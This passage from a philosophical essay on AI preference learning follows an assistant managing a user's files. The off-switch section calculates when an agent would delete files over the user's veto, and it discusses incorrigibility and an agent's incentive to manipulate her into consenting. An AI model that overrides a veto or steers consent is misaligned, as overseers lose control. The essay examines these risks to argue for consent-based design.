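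Her preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that she has no ranking of A and B. She likes fewer clicks and fewer folders, but has no settled view of how much of one is worth how much of the other. This differs from liking A and B equally, because then any improvement to A would make her prefer A. Suppose the agent adds a small search box to A, and her scores for it rise to 8.5 and 6.5. She still prefers B when the folders come first. The agent should say that she has no preference between them, explain what each does better and leave the choice to her.

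Treating an incomplete preference as a tie can harm the overseer. An agent might replace the improved A with B, since she doesn't rank one above the other, and later replace B with the original A for the same reason. Neither swap violates her preferences, yet she has lost the search box. Bernheim and Rangel's guarantee against such losses doesn't cover swaps between options she hasn't ranked, so the agent has to remember what it has already given up.

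The philosopher Ruth Chang also argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, as with two very different but attractive careers. She calls such options "on a par." A small improvement to one needn't make it better than the other, so Mara's choices alone wouldn't show whether A and B are on a par or her preferences are incomplete. Unlike incompleteness, parity is itself a result of comparing the options. More thought might give Mara a ranking if she has never considered how to weigh clicks against clutter, but it may change nothing if she has thought about it thoroughly and finds the layouts on a par. In the latter case, the agent should tell her that the layouts are closely matched in different ways, that more comparison probably won't produce a winner and that she can reasonably pick either.

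Some philosophers think that Chang's cases are cases of vagueness. The agent doesn't need to settle this, since on either view it should stop searching for a hidden preference. It matters more whether Mara's answers vary because she doesn't know enough about the layouts, and evidence can help the agent tell. If her answers become consistent as she learns more, she probably had, or has now formed, a definite preference. If she fully understands both layouts and still gives opposite answers to the two wordings, there is probably no single ranking to find.

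An AI that stores one number for each layout can't record most of these distinctions, because equal numbers would mean a tie. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests alternatives such as partial rankings and values with several components. Mara's two columns of scores are a simple example. If the AI ranks one layout above another only when it scores higher in both columns, the improved A ranks above the original A, and both remain unranked against B.

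Sometimes a system needs a single ranking anyway. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey to go on. The doctor can reasonably adjust the answers to fit a workable model, as long as nobody claims that the adjusted preferences were already in the patient's mind. They call this regularisation. An agent could do the same for Mara's folder if it told her that the choice between A and B was its own.

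A defender of the reduction can accept all of this, because Mara's lack of a settled preference between A and B is itself a fact about her. The question "does she prefer one of them?" then has a definite answer, which is no. But the agent can't learn from that fact which layout to install.

### Aiming to be a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that learning a single reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Elsewhere, preferences change and depend on context, so it's unclear what matching them would mean. The paper proposes that an AI instead follow standards that suit its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

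In the case of Mara's folder, a good assistant that noticed her two rankings would rule out C, show her A and B side by side, and make sure she could switch back later. It wouldn't order the facts to steer her toward a particular answer. None of this requires there to be a fact about whether she prefers A to B, and an auditor could check it without knowing her preference.

But Mara's wants still matter under this role. A good assistant doesn't offer a choice between A and B to someone who has already said she can't stand B, so the agent still has to work out when Mara has a settled view and what it is, with all the usual difficulties of detecting a preference. The proposal replaces only the search for a preference that may not exist. That is a real gain, but the replacement standard comes partly from outside Mara, so accepting it means giving up the claim that facts about her are enough to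 settle what the agent should do.

The standard also needs a source, and people's judgments about assistants may depend on wording too. Many people might say yes if asked whether a good assistant should spare a busy person a trivial decision about folders, and might also say yes if asked whether it should let her arrange her own files.

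## Would asking what the overseer would endorse on reflection give one answer?

Mara's ranking of layouts A and B depends on how the question is worded, but she answered quickly and with little at stake. Perhaps she would settle on one answer if she knew more and had longer to think, and perhaps the agent should act on that answer. Many philosophers have defined what is good for a person as what that person would want under such conditions, and some alignment theorists have followed them.

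Idealisation is attractive mainly because it allows that a person can be wrong about what she wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. If her present desire settled the matter, the marriage would be good for her. A person can also not want something she would enjoy, such as pineapple if she has never tasted it. If Mara has forgotten that the drafts would win her argument with the client, her wish to be rid of them is like the woman's wish to marry.

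Theorists differ over how to improve the person before asking what they would want. Peter Railton (1986) held that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he could look at his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. David Lewis (1989) required only that the person imagine the options accurately. Eliezer Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), is for a powerful AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. His proposal applies equally well to a single overseer.

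David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies improving the person at all. We change a watch's flat battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to change the battery. These theorists hold that Mara's wants make things good for her, rather than merely indicating what is good. Enoch concludes that they have no reason to prefer her informed wants to her actual ones, unless they tacitly assume a truth about her good that doesn't depend on her wants.

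Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her rinse her mouth between flavours and would vary the order. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste, without assuming that she ought to like any particular flavour. In the same way, a desire based on a false picture of an option isn't quite a desire for that option. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

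Sobel's reply seems right about the drafts. If Mara pictures forty useless files but some of them are evidence, the agent wouldn't be doing quite what she wants. But the reply only justifies showing her what each option would really be like, and most versions of idealisation also change the person in some way, such as making her calmer, kinder or more consistent.

### When learning the facts removes the want

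Even giving her the facts can go wrong. Suppose Mara would like a summary of the archive before she decides what to do with it, and suppose the agent uses this definition:

Mara wants X if and only if she would want X were she fully informed.

A fully informed Mara already knows what is in the archive, so she doesn't want a summary. By the definition, the actual Mara doesn't want one either, and the agent should skip it. This kind of mistake is called the conditional fallacy, and Robertson (2003) discusses it in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*. It consists of defining something by what would happen under a condition, while overlooking that the condition would change the thing being defined.

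Railton's wording avoids the problem by making the informed Mara an adviser who considers what the actual, uninformed Mara should want. The adviser can recommend a summary without needing one herself. Robertson describes Sobel's example of a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want again. An adviser who had tried it would not want it again but would still recommend it to someone who hadn't.

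But the person may have no reason to listen to this adviser. Connie Rosati raised the problem in a 1995 paper that Norlin (1995) reviewed. Imagine a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully what this is like for them, her adviser must feel their discomfort, which takes empathy the woman may lack. If the adviser then recommends tact, the woman may care no more than someone who hates chocolate would care about a chocolate-lover's recommendation. Norlin thinks that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question.

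Rosati also doubted that one adviser could compare very different lives. It takes different sorts of people to appreciate a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could become either sort might have no stable personality from which to prefer one life. Sobel had similarly argued in 1994 that an adviser who sampled several possible first kisses could no longer experience the next as a first kiss.

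Perhaps the adviser could forget each life before trying the next. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, explains that the adviser would then judge from several points of view, that the judgments might conflict, and that someone would need a way to combine them. But Gwern points out that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other way of making decisions. Norlin similarly suggests that a person's good might depend on what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing.

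That weaker standard is enough for Mara's folder. She doesn't need to live several lives to understand what losing forty files would be like. The objections are stronger when a choice would change what kind of person she is, as having children might. But if the standard requires less than full information, someone has to decide which information she should get and what she should do with it.

### The procedure creates the answer

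Carlsmith examined that decision in an earlier essay, *On the limits of idealized values*. He had thought idealisation was roughly the right account of value, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot that wants only paperclips. Its programmers have written this goal in a particular slot in its software. They could make Clippy far more intelligent, then read the slot to check that it had kept its values. They also wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it valued.

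Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, although he allows that this is open to dispute. People have beliefs, feelings, habits and half-formed principles, which idealisation is supposed to turn into something that does the job of Clippy's slot. On this view, Mara's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't require it to leave them unchanged. If Carlsmith is right, the method of reflection would partly create the θ in an assistance game, so θ wouldn't already be hidden in her head.

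His best example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Knowing how his view would change doesn't tell him whether to trust the later view, or whether his idealised self should have read the book.

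A test could exclude any influence that could have persuaded him of anything at all, such as an orator who can make any message convincing. It would not exclude the novel, which works because of its content. It would also count against some ordinary attachments, since people who love their home town would usually have loved a different one if they had grown up there.

Someone therefore has to choose the procedure. Carlsmith considers whether we could choose it without consulting the person's attitudes, based on her actual attitudes, or based on the attitudes she would have if idealised.

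#### Choosing without consulting her

Full information is the most promising neutral standard, because a person who had it would have nothing left to learn from the world. But she might reach different conclusions from the same information depending on the order in which she learned it. Suppose that before deciding whether to delete the drafts, Mara reads her old emails with the client and a colleague's essay about the relief of throwing away old work. If she reads the emails first, she becomes wary, finds the essay naive and keeps everything. If she reads the essay first, she sees in the emails the kind of quarrel she should leave behind, and she deletes the drafts.

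Information also doesn't determine how she should weigh a neat principle against a strong intuition, or explain why a decision made calmly is better than one made in the heat of the moment. And a being with full information would hardly resemble her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something like happiness but probably aren't conscious. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

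#### Choosing by what she already thinks

Mara could choose the procedure herself. She might trust the judgments she makes when rested and after hearing both sides. This fits the idea that the standard should be hers, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the drafts. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group divided over voting systems to vote on the matter using the best system.

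It is also unclear why the overseer's views about procedures should overrule her other wants. He gives the case of Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and although most of us would favor the wish, the fact that it is about the other desire isn't much of a reason to give it priority.

This option is also a problem for anyone who adopted idealisation to allow for people being mistaken. If Mara's preferred procedure is beyond question, she can't be mistaken in preferring it. Yet some people might choose a procedure that locked in false beliefs before they had learned anything.

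#### Choosing by what she would think later

It would be circular to reply that such people wouldn't choose that procedure if they had reflected properly, because "properly" refers to a procedure we haven't chosen yet.

Accepting any procedure that a person would approve of after going through it would break the circle, but it would rule out far too few procedures. The altruist would approve of the novel once it had made him an egoist, and a skilled brainwasher would make sure his victims approved of the brainwashing.

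Adding more checks doesn't help either. Suppose the standard is what ten copies of Mara would conclude after a thousand years of discussion. Carlsmith responds to this kind of standard by asking why not use a hundred copies, or add another panel to review each step. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, since a longer process might have caught a mistake.

### A person with several parts

People are hard to idealise partly because they want conflicting things. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum essay, represents a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns the parts' goals into actions. "What the person wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce. The essay argues that alignment proposals usually rely on one of these meanings without making the choice explicit.

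The essay describes an AI that serves only the requested output. A user asks for help being more productive at work. The AI notices that she also gives time to friends, family, sport and art, and concludes that she would work more if she stopped caring about them. It has done what she asked, but at the expense of the parts of her that care about those other things.

An AI that serves the parts can go wrong in the opposite way. In another example, someone asks for a good place to go on holiday with a partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner debate, decides that the person secretly wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Even if the AI predicted the debate correctly, the person hadn't had it, and might reasonably object to the AI acting on the outcome.

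More thinking time might not benefit the parts equally. The essay points out that some goals are easier to work out than others, and these could gain an advantage. Mara can easily apply her preference for a tidy folder, but her concern about future disputes requires her to imagine which disputes might arise and which drafts would matter in them. If she reflects for ten minutes, she may favor tidiness because she hasn't finished thinking about the rest.

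The overseer's preferences about her own preferences don't clearly settle the conflict. She may wish she cared less about tidiness, and there may be several stable ways to reconcile all her wants and wishes. The essay therefore concludes that coherent extrapolated volition addresses the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could build.

### Which part of the question is factual?

Asking what Mara would endorse on reflection combines two questions, which procedure counts as reflection and what she would say after going through it. If the procedure is "reread the client's emails for ten minutes," the second question is about how she is disposed to respond. The agent can be right or wrong about that, and her past reactions to old emails are evidence. If her answer would also depend on her mood or whether she has eaten, the agent can give a probability or describe the procedure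 in more detail.

So the reduction may well hold for R(P) once someone has specified the reflection procedure P. The phrase "what the overseer would endorse on reflection" doesn't specify P, which does no harm if every sensible procedure leads to the same answer. But if the emails would lead her to keep the drafts and the essay would lead her to delete them, the agent can know both facts and still not know which to act on.

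Asking which procedure Mara would choose after reflecting on procedures would only add one more fact of the same kind. Even if Carlsmith's honest oracle answered every such question, she would still have to decide which answers to trust.

### Do different procedures agree?

The disagreement may be rare in practice. Carlsmith notes that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend its resources eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him whichever self he trusts. Almost any way of reflecting would lead Mara to keep the only copy of a signed contract and let the agent delete temporary files. The agent could act on those answers without a theory of idealisation, and many of the questions an assistant faces are like this.

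For harder questions, there is little evidence about whether people's answers converge as they reflect. Carlsmith guesses that individual deliberators' conclusions are fairly sensitive to where they start. The people who judged kidney cases for Boerstler and colleagues were mostly consistent over ten sessions, but answering the same question repeatedly doesn't show what they would say after learning more and thinking it through.

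Better experiments would be hard to run on one person. Mara can read the emails and the essay in either order, but she can't try both orders with a fresh mind. Researchers could randomly assign the two orders to many people and learn whether order matters on average. They still wouldn't know what Mara would have concluded had she read them in the other order. A simulated Mara could try both, but the models that Peng and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how individuals differ even on ordinary survey questions. So R(P) may be determinate for a given procedure and still be very hard to detect.

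Agreement wouldn't necessarily give the answer authority either. Carlsmith worries that some persuasive idea, like the one in the novel, might convince every version of him that looked into enough arguments. All the procedures would then agree, but he might still think now that they had gone wrong. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith responded that the friend could simply reject that self.

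A commenter on his essay suggested starting with small improvements that are easy to accept, such as removing an urgent threat, and letting the improved person choose the next one. For Mara, this might mean asking her again tomorrow, when she is no longer furious with her colleague. This seems a good rule for an assistant. But the commenter admitted that it becomes less useful once the obvious problems are gone, and that even an early step can change the balance between conflicting desires.

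### Looking at all the routes together

If no single way of reflecting deserves special trust, an agent that could predict R(P) well might list the ways Mara could reflect and record the conclusion each one leads to. The result would then not depend on which document she happened to open first.

The agent would still need a rule for turning the list into a decision. It could act only on what every procedure supports, but then a single bizarre procedure could block a sensible conclusion unless someone excluded it. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for wordings has the same problem.

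Counting Mara's decisions across reading orders has the same problem as averaging over wordings. Ten documents can be read in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Suppose Mara would keep the drafts after reading the documents in 70% of those orders. That is a fact about her, but it favours keeping the drafts only if each order deserves the same weight.

The survey is more useful as information for her. If she learns that her answer changes with whether she reads the emails or the essay first, she can see that the decision depends on how much the old dispute still matters to her. She may find that easy to judge, and if she doesn't, she at least knows that the agent isn't withholding a single verdict that her better self would reach. If the agent instead picks the reading order for her, it can influence the result.

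### Choosing whom to trust

Carlsmith's own solution is to treat hypothetical selves as advisers whom the actual person may or may not follow. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see other people's lives as vividly as his own. He trusts this ghost a good deal, partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He can also imagine the ghost founding a civilisation of enquirers, but he trusts them less as they become stranger, and whether they have gone wrong becomes more something he has to decide than something he can discover.

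On this view, Mara's psychology doesn't have to settle in advance which self she should obey, because she partly creates the standard by choosing. Carlsmith compares this to existentialism and admits he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. A defender of the reduction could reply that there may be a fact about which adviser Mara would choose today. But this fact would again depend on how she made the choice, and if she hasn't decided yet, predicting her decision isn't a substitute for her making it.

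Carlsmith used this view to argue that alignment needs no great philosophical breakthrough. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, objected that the view is itself a proposed solution to metaethics, the study of what value judgments are and what could make them true. If the view is correct, Dai argued, it would be such a breakthrough. Dai is very uncertain about metaethics and doesn't want humanity to bet its future on any one theory.

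The objection is a good one because some of the alternatives would change the conclusion about P. If there were truths about value that didn't depend on anyone's attitudes, Enoch's comparison with the watch would work, and the best procedure would be the one that tracked those truths most reliably. If good reflection always led people to them, there could be one answer to what Mara would endorse. But that answer would get its authority from the truths about value, not from Mara, so facts about her alone still wouldn't settle what the agent should do. Other realists think even ideal reflection might miss the truth, in which case her reflective answer could be definite but wrong.

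One reason Carlsmith has given in comments for doubting that such independent truths exist is that their defenders can't explain why human beliefs would match them. A commenter replied that people may not have found the explanation yet. That seems fair, so Carlsmith's argument still depends on a view that many philosophers reject.

Mara's agent can avoid most of this dispute by naming the procedure of reflection when it reports a prediction. If it says "You'd probably keep these if you reread the client's emails first," she can check by rereading them. Saying "Deep down, you want to keep these" would instead assume that one of her possible selves has authority, which she may never have given to any of them.

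## Is saying what you want a report or a decision?

So far, Mara's answers have mostly counted as evidence of what she wants. When she says "delete the drafts," the agent considers how accurate her words are, as a doctor would with a thermometer reading. Some philosophers think this misdescribes what people usually do when they say what they want. On their view, Mara often makes up her mind by answering, and a decision can't be inaccurate in the way a reading can.

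### Finding out what you want

On the first account, someone who says what she wants is reporting what she has noticed about her own mind. She has a better view of it than anyone else, but she can still misreport it. The best argument for this account is that people do find out what they want, sometimes to their surprise. The philosopher Crispin Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, takes an example from Jane Austen. Emma has never thought of Mr Knightley, a family friend, as a possible husband. When her friend Harriet confesses to loving him, Emma is dismayed and wonders why. After a few minutes she realises that he must marry nobody but her. She works this out from her own reaction, as an observant friend might have done, rather than deciding to want it, and in real life she could have been wrong.

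People also deceive themselves. A man may announce every January that he intends to learn Italian but never open the textbook. We would naturally say that he never really intended to and was wrong about himself. Similarly, many of the people in Wu's experiment defended choices they hadn't made.

But most statements about wants aren't like Emma's. Someone who says she'd like soup for lunch hasn't reviewed her past behaviour, and it would be odd to ask her for evidence. Wright adds that nobody can lose all authority on such matters. If a friend turns out to have poor colour vision, we can stop trusting anything he says about colours. But we can't decide that he is sincere and understands his own words, yet is chronically wrong about what he hopes, believes and intends, because we would then hardly be treating him as someone with hopes and intentions at all.

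We can hardly make sense of someone being generally wrong about what they want. This would be strange if people knew their wants by a kind of inner observation, because any method of observation can turn out to be faulty. A defender of the observation account could reply that inner observation happens to be very reliable. That would explain why general error is rare, but not why we can hardly make sense of it.

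### Making up your mind by answering

*Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) explains this authority differently. A person answers a theoretical question about their own mind, such as "What was I about to do?", by finding out what is already there, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. The same words can express either kind of question. Mara might say "I don't know what I want" because she suspects she has a hidden motive, or because she hasn't finished thinking.

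When she answers a deliberative question, she mostly thinks about the subject of the question rather than about herself. If she is asked whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky. If she is asked whether she wants the drafts, she thinks about the client, the clutter and the chance of another dispute. Moran calls an answer reached in this way an avowal. She doesn't need evidence about her psychology to give one, because she is deciding what to believe or want. Her answer has special authority because nobody else can decide that for her.

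In *Replies to Critics* (2007), Moran gives the example of someone wondering how to treat a friend who has written a manuscript. The person concludes, "No, on balance, I don't want to tell him what a reader said." This conclusion is itself the want, so the person doesn't have to do anything more to acquire it. Someone who decides what another person should want would still have to find a way to get them to want it.

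Charles Taylor had argued that putting a feeling into words can change it. A person who comes to see her guilt as groundless usually feels differently afterwards, so her description does more than report a fixed feeling. Moran accepts this, but adds that a description changes nothing unless she believes it, and that her new view doesn't alter what she felt before. If Mara says "I suppose I'm keeping these out of spite," and believes it, she may stop wanting the drafts, but it will still be true that she wanted them this morning.

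Some descriptions make themselves true. If Mara sincerely says she is torn about the drafts, she is at least a little torn, because having doubts is part of being torn. But she can't become wholehearted by saying that she is.

Wright's view of intention is the most precise version of the second account. Ali Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, sets it out as a conditional:

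If conditions are good, then Mara intends to delete the archive if and only if she judges that she intends to delete it.

Good conditions require that she has the concepts she needs, is paying attention to the question and isn't deceiving herself. Someone who holds the first account could also accept the conditional, and say that under good conditions people are excellent observers of their own intentions. On Wright's reading, her judgement helps to settle what she intends, rather than tracking a fact that was settled without it.

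Richard Holton objected in *Intention detecting* (1994) that this confuses two questions. People's judgements might help to fix what counts as an intention, and each person might still detect her own, just as astronomers decided what counts as a planet but still need telescopes to find one. If Holton is right, Wright's conditional alone doesn't refute the first account, and the case against it depends mostly on Moran's argument that people answer such questions by thinking about something other than themselves.

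### The man who never learned Italian

The obvious objection to the second account is that it can't explain Emma or the man with the textbook. If saying what one wants settles what one wants, nobody could discover a want or be deceived about one.

Neither philosopher claims that saying what you want always settles what you want. Moran denies that people are infallible about their own attitudes and accepts that they have no first-person authority over some of them. Someone may conclude from her own behaviour that she resents her sister, while seeing nothing to resent. She then knows about her resentment only as a therapist might, which Moran takes as a sign that something has gone wrong. Wright accepts that Emma really discovered that she loved Knightley, but he doesn't treat this kind of discovery as the basic case. She inferred her love from her dismay at Harriet's news, and that inference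 had to start from something she knew without inferring it, which was the dismay.

Self-deception is harder for Wright to accommodate. It covers nearly every way of being wrong about one's intentions, so a condition that rules it out risks reducing the conditional to the claim that Mara is right whenever she isn't wrong. Wright's solution, as Hossein Khani explains, is to presume that a person isn't deceiving herself, and so to accept what she says, unless there is definite evidence of self-deception. Hossein Khani thinks Wright could drop the condition altogether, because wholesale self-deception is barely intelligible and isolated cases don't threaten a general theory of intention. That may be enough for the theory, but it is less helpful to an agent, which deals only with isolated cases.

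In *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, Carlos Moya (2006) argues that Moran's account risks circularity or a regress, and that it fits badly with beliefs nobody formed by deliberating. The second point applies to wants too. Mara never weighed reasons for liking order, so she doesn't seem to be deciding anything when she says she likes it. The regress also looks like a real danger. To decide about the drafts, she must know how much the dispute with the client matters to her. If she could know that only by deciding it, she would need to know something else first.

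Saying what you want seems to be sometimes a report and sometimes a decision. Emma couldn't simply choose whether she wanted Knightley, whereas the soup-eater had no existing preference to discover. A single answer can include both, as when Mara reports that the dispute still worries her and then decides what to do about the drafts.

What she is doing when she answers depends largely on the question. "Did you mean the archive on Tuesday?" calls for a report. Any authority she had over what she meant ended on Tuesday, so on Wednesday she can only rely on her memory. "Would you miss the drafts next month?" calls for a prediction, and a colleague who has watched her throw things away before might predict better. "Shall I delete them?" calls mainly for a decision. The agent should therefore be more willing to doubt her answers to the first two questions, and needs a much better reason to overrule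 her answer to the third.

Wright's presumption also helps with the forty old drafts, where Mara's behaviour alone couldn't show whether she was procrastinating or only grumbling. If she now says, "I want them gone," the agent should believe her, because overruling her wouldn't make better sense of the past two years. This presumption is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Wright finds a general version of it in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and admits that adopting such a rule while refusing to explain why it holds can look dogmatic. Assistants have an independent reason to follow the rule, since the files are Mara's.

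### Predicting an answer and asking for it

If an answer is partly a decision, even a perfect prediction of it can't replace asking. Even if the agent knows for certain that Mara would say "delete them," she hasn't said it yet. Similarly, a man who takes his neighbour's car without asking doesn't have permission, even if he knows the neighbour would have lent it. The neighbour may not mind much, but the man has made a decision that belonged to the neighbour.

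The prediction isn't much use to Mara either while she is making up her mind. If the agent tells her she will choose to delete the drafts, she can't just take its word for it, as she might if it told her where a file was, because she still has to work out whether to delete them.

A defender of the reduction can rightly point out that what Mara would decide if asked is still a factual question, and the answer is often all an assistant needs. An agent shouldn't have to ask permission to close a window, for example. But in such cases Mara has usually already decided to leave small things to the agent's judgement, when she handed over the job. The agent may act on its predictions of what she would decide because she delegated those choices to it, and only within the limits of what she delegated.

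### Patients who can't answer

Doctors have had to deal with this difference for decades, because they must often treat patients who are unconscious or too confused to decide. Under the usual standard, called substituted judgement, a surrogate, typically a close relative, should choose what the patient would have chosen.

Surrogates often mispredict what patients would choose. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that put the same hypothetical medical scenarios to patients and their surrogates. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Random guessing between accepting and refusing treatment would be right 50% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had picked them, or when the two had discussed treatment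 beforehand.

These studies check surrogates' predictions against what patients said about illnesses most of them didn't have. People's answers to such unfamiliar questions tend to be unstable, so some of the surrogates' apparent errors may be cases in which the patient had no settled preference to predict.

Even so, the figure suggests that a statistical model might do as well as a daughter. In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues found that guessing the most common choice predicted elderly patients' answers as well as their chosen surrogates did. In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor," which would predict a patient's choice from what similar people say they would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues suggested adapting a language model to the individual patient,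 using material such as her writing and earlier medical decisions.

Some objections concern the kind of evidence the predictor uses. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compared the original predictor with a court that convicts someone because most people in a crowd were guilty. If that is wrong in court, Sharadin argued, we should worry about deciding a patient's treatment by what most people like her want. Earp and colleagues' version partly avoids this problem because it draws on evidence about the patient herself.

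Other critics hold that respecting a patient involves recognising her freedom to choose, as well as giving her the treatment she would have chosen. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler (2022) replied that such concerns give no reason to reject a predictor. This seems right for patients who can't decide, because there is no decision to respect, relatives are also only predicting what the patient would choose, and a bad prediction doesn't respect her freedom more than a good one.

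The critics' point is stronger when the patient can still speak. If accuracy were all that mattered, a good enough predictor could replace the patient herself, not just her relatives. A surgeon could operate based on the forecast and tell her afterwards. Most people would presumably object even if the forecast was correct. The patient would be complaining that nobody had asked her, not that the surgeon had guessed wrong. So the objection probably doesn't come just from a lifetime of dealing with people who predict badly, and it may not fade as machines improve.

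This also affects what the 68% shows. A woman who names her daughter as surrogate may hope her daughter will guess correctly, or may want her daughter to be the one who decides. In the second case, using a machine instead would override the decision she made while she was able to, even if the machine were more accurate. Jakob Mainz, replying to Jardas and colleagues, raised the related problem that a patient may prefer not to have a predictor used on her. A predictor might be able to forecast that preference too, but this is unlikely to reassure a patient who holds it.

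### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The same distinction matters in a dispute about whether an AI would let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) uses an assistance game to show why an AI that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it.

Suppose deleting the drafts is worth 4 to Mara if she is better off without them and −6 if she isn't, while leaving them alone is worth 0. The agent can delete them at once, or propose the deletion and let her veto it. Assume for now that she vetoes it only when it would be bad for her. If the agent is 80% confident that she is better off without them, then

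Delete at once: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0
Let her decide: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

Deferring to her is worth 1.2, because her veto prevents the harmful deletions and none of the good ones. The advantage shrinks as the agent learns more about her:

| Agent's confidence | Delete at once | Let her decide | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.00 | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
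| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

At 99% confidence, interrupting her isn't worthwhile if it lowers the value she gets by 0.1. If she also mistakenly vetoes one good deletion in twenty, letting her decide is worth only 0.99 × 0.95 × 4 = 3.76, so the agent does better by ignoring her even when asking does her no harm. With that error rate, it should stop deferring once its confidence passes about 97%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. If wants are facts to be learned, an AI that has learned all it can from a person gains nothing by letting her correct it. The problem arises even when the AI is uncertain. Suppose the agent is still only 80% confident, but has noticed that Mara vetoes every deletion, good or bad. It then learns nothing from her "stop". Its confidence stays at 80%, and deleting the drafts still has an expected value of 2.0. It should therefore delete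 them over her objection, even though it thinks there is a one in five chance that she is right.

Researchers who favour assistance games, such as Stuart Russell, usually reply that this is less alarming than it sounds. An AI that knows what Mara wants will do it, so she won't need to stop it. An AI that might be wrong should keep some doubt, and it will have more to learn as her wants change. High stakes also give it a reason to defer, even when it is confident. If Mara lost 600 instead of 6 from a wrong deletion, an agent that was 99% confident would gain about 5.8 by letting her decide, after allowing for her mistaken vetoes.

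This is a good reply as long as the agent's probabilities are sound. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in how designers had set up the AI's possible goals removed its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Mara's agent might have been built to consider only two possibilities, that she cares about tidiness or that she cares about disk space. It would then never consider that she needs evidence against a client. As it learned more, it would become more confident in one of the two wrong answers and attribute her protests to her usual caution. It would therefore expect to learn nothing from her correction just when she most needed to correct it.

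A second objection applies even if the agent's model of Mara is perfect. The calculation counts her veto only as information about what is good for her. If the choice about her files is hers to make, the agent should stop when she says no, even if her refusal gives it no new information.

The designers could try to include this by assigning some value to her being asked. If she valued it at 0.5, even a fully certain agent would ask before deleting the drafts. But the agent would then treat her say as one more thing she enjoys, like a tidy folder, and would overrule her whenever it expected enough benefit. Making her permission a condition of the deletion, whatever the agent believes, would be closer to how people treat each other's property. Claude Code's permission checker already works roughly like this.

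Under this condition, Mara will sometimes veto things that would have been good for her. At 99% confidence, the agent estimates that deferring to her loses an average of 0.14 per deletion. She would probably accept that loss to have an agent that stops when she tells it to, even when its model of her is wrong. The condition prevents the agent from acting on consent it has only predicted, but not from talking her into consenting.

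## Can an AI learn what someone wants when it can also change it?

An agent that can't act without Mara's consent can still influence whether she gives it. Sorting her folder properly might take hours, while deleting everything except the current files takes seconds. If the agent gets full reward for doing whatever she ends up asking for, it has an incentive to get her to ask for deletion.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn a goal from people while already acting on it. They examined which ways of learning give such an agent a reason to manipulate the people it learns from. Their main definition, uninfluenceable learning, is probably the most precise version of the idea that an AI discovers what a person wants without helping to produce it.

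### Discovering a goal and choosing one

By the end of its work, the agent has a history, which is a record of everything it did and everything it observed in response. A learning process is any rule that turns a complete history into a probability for each possible goal:

P(goal | history)

This definition is deliberately loose. It includes processes that nobody would normally call learning, such as an agent writing "delete" on a piece of paper, reading it back and adopting what it reads as its goal.

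Uninfluenceable learning adds a requirement. The agent has beliefs about which world it is in, where a "world" (the paper's word is "environment") includes how everything would respond to whatever the agent might do. One fact about Mara's world is what she would say to each question the agent could ask. The agent can find out which world it is in, but it can't choose one. Its learning is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on the world, so that its probabilities for goals come entirely from its beliefs about worlds:

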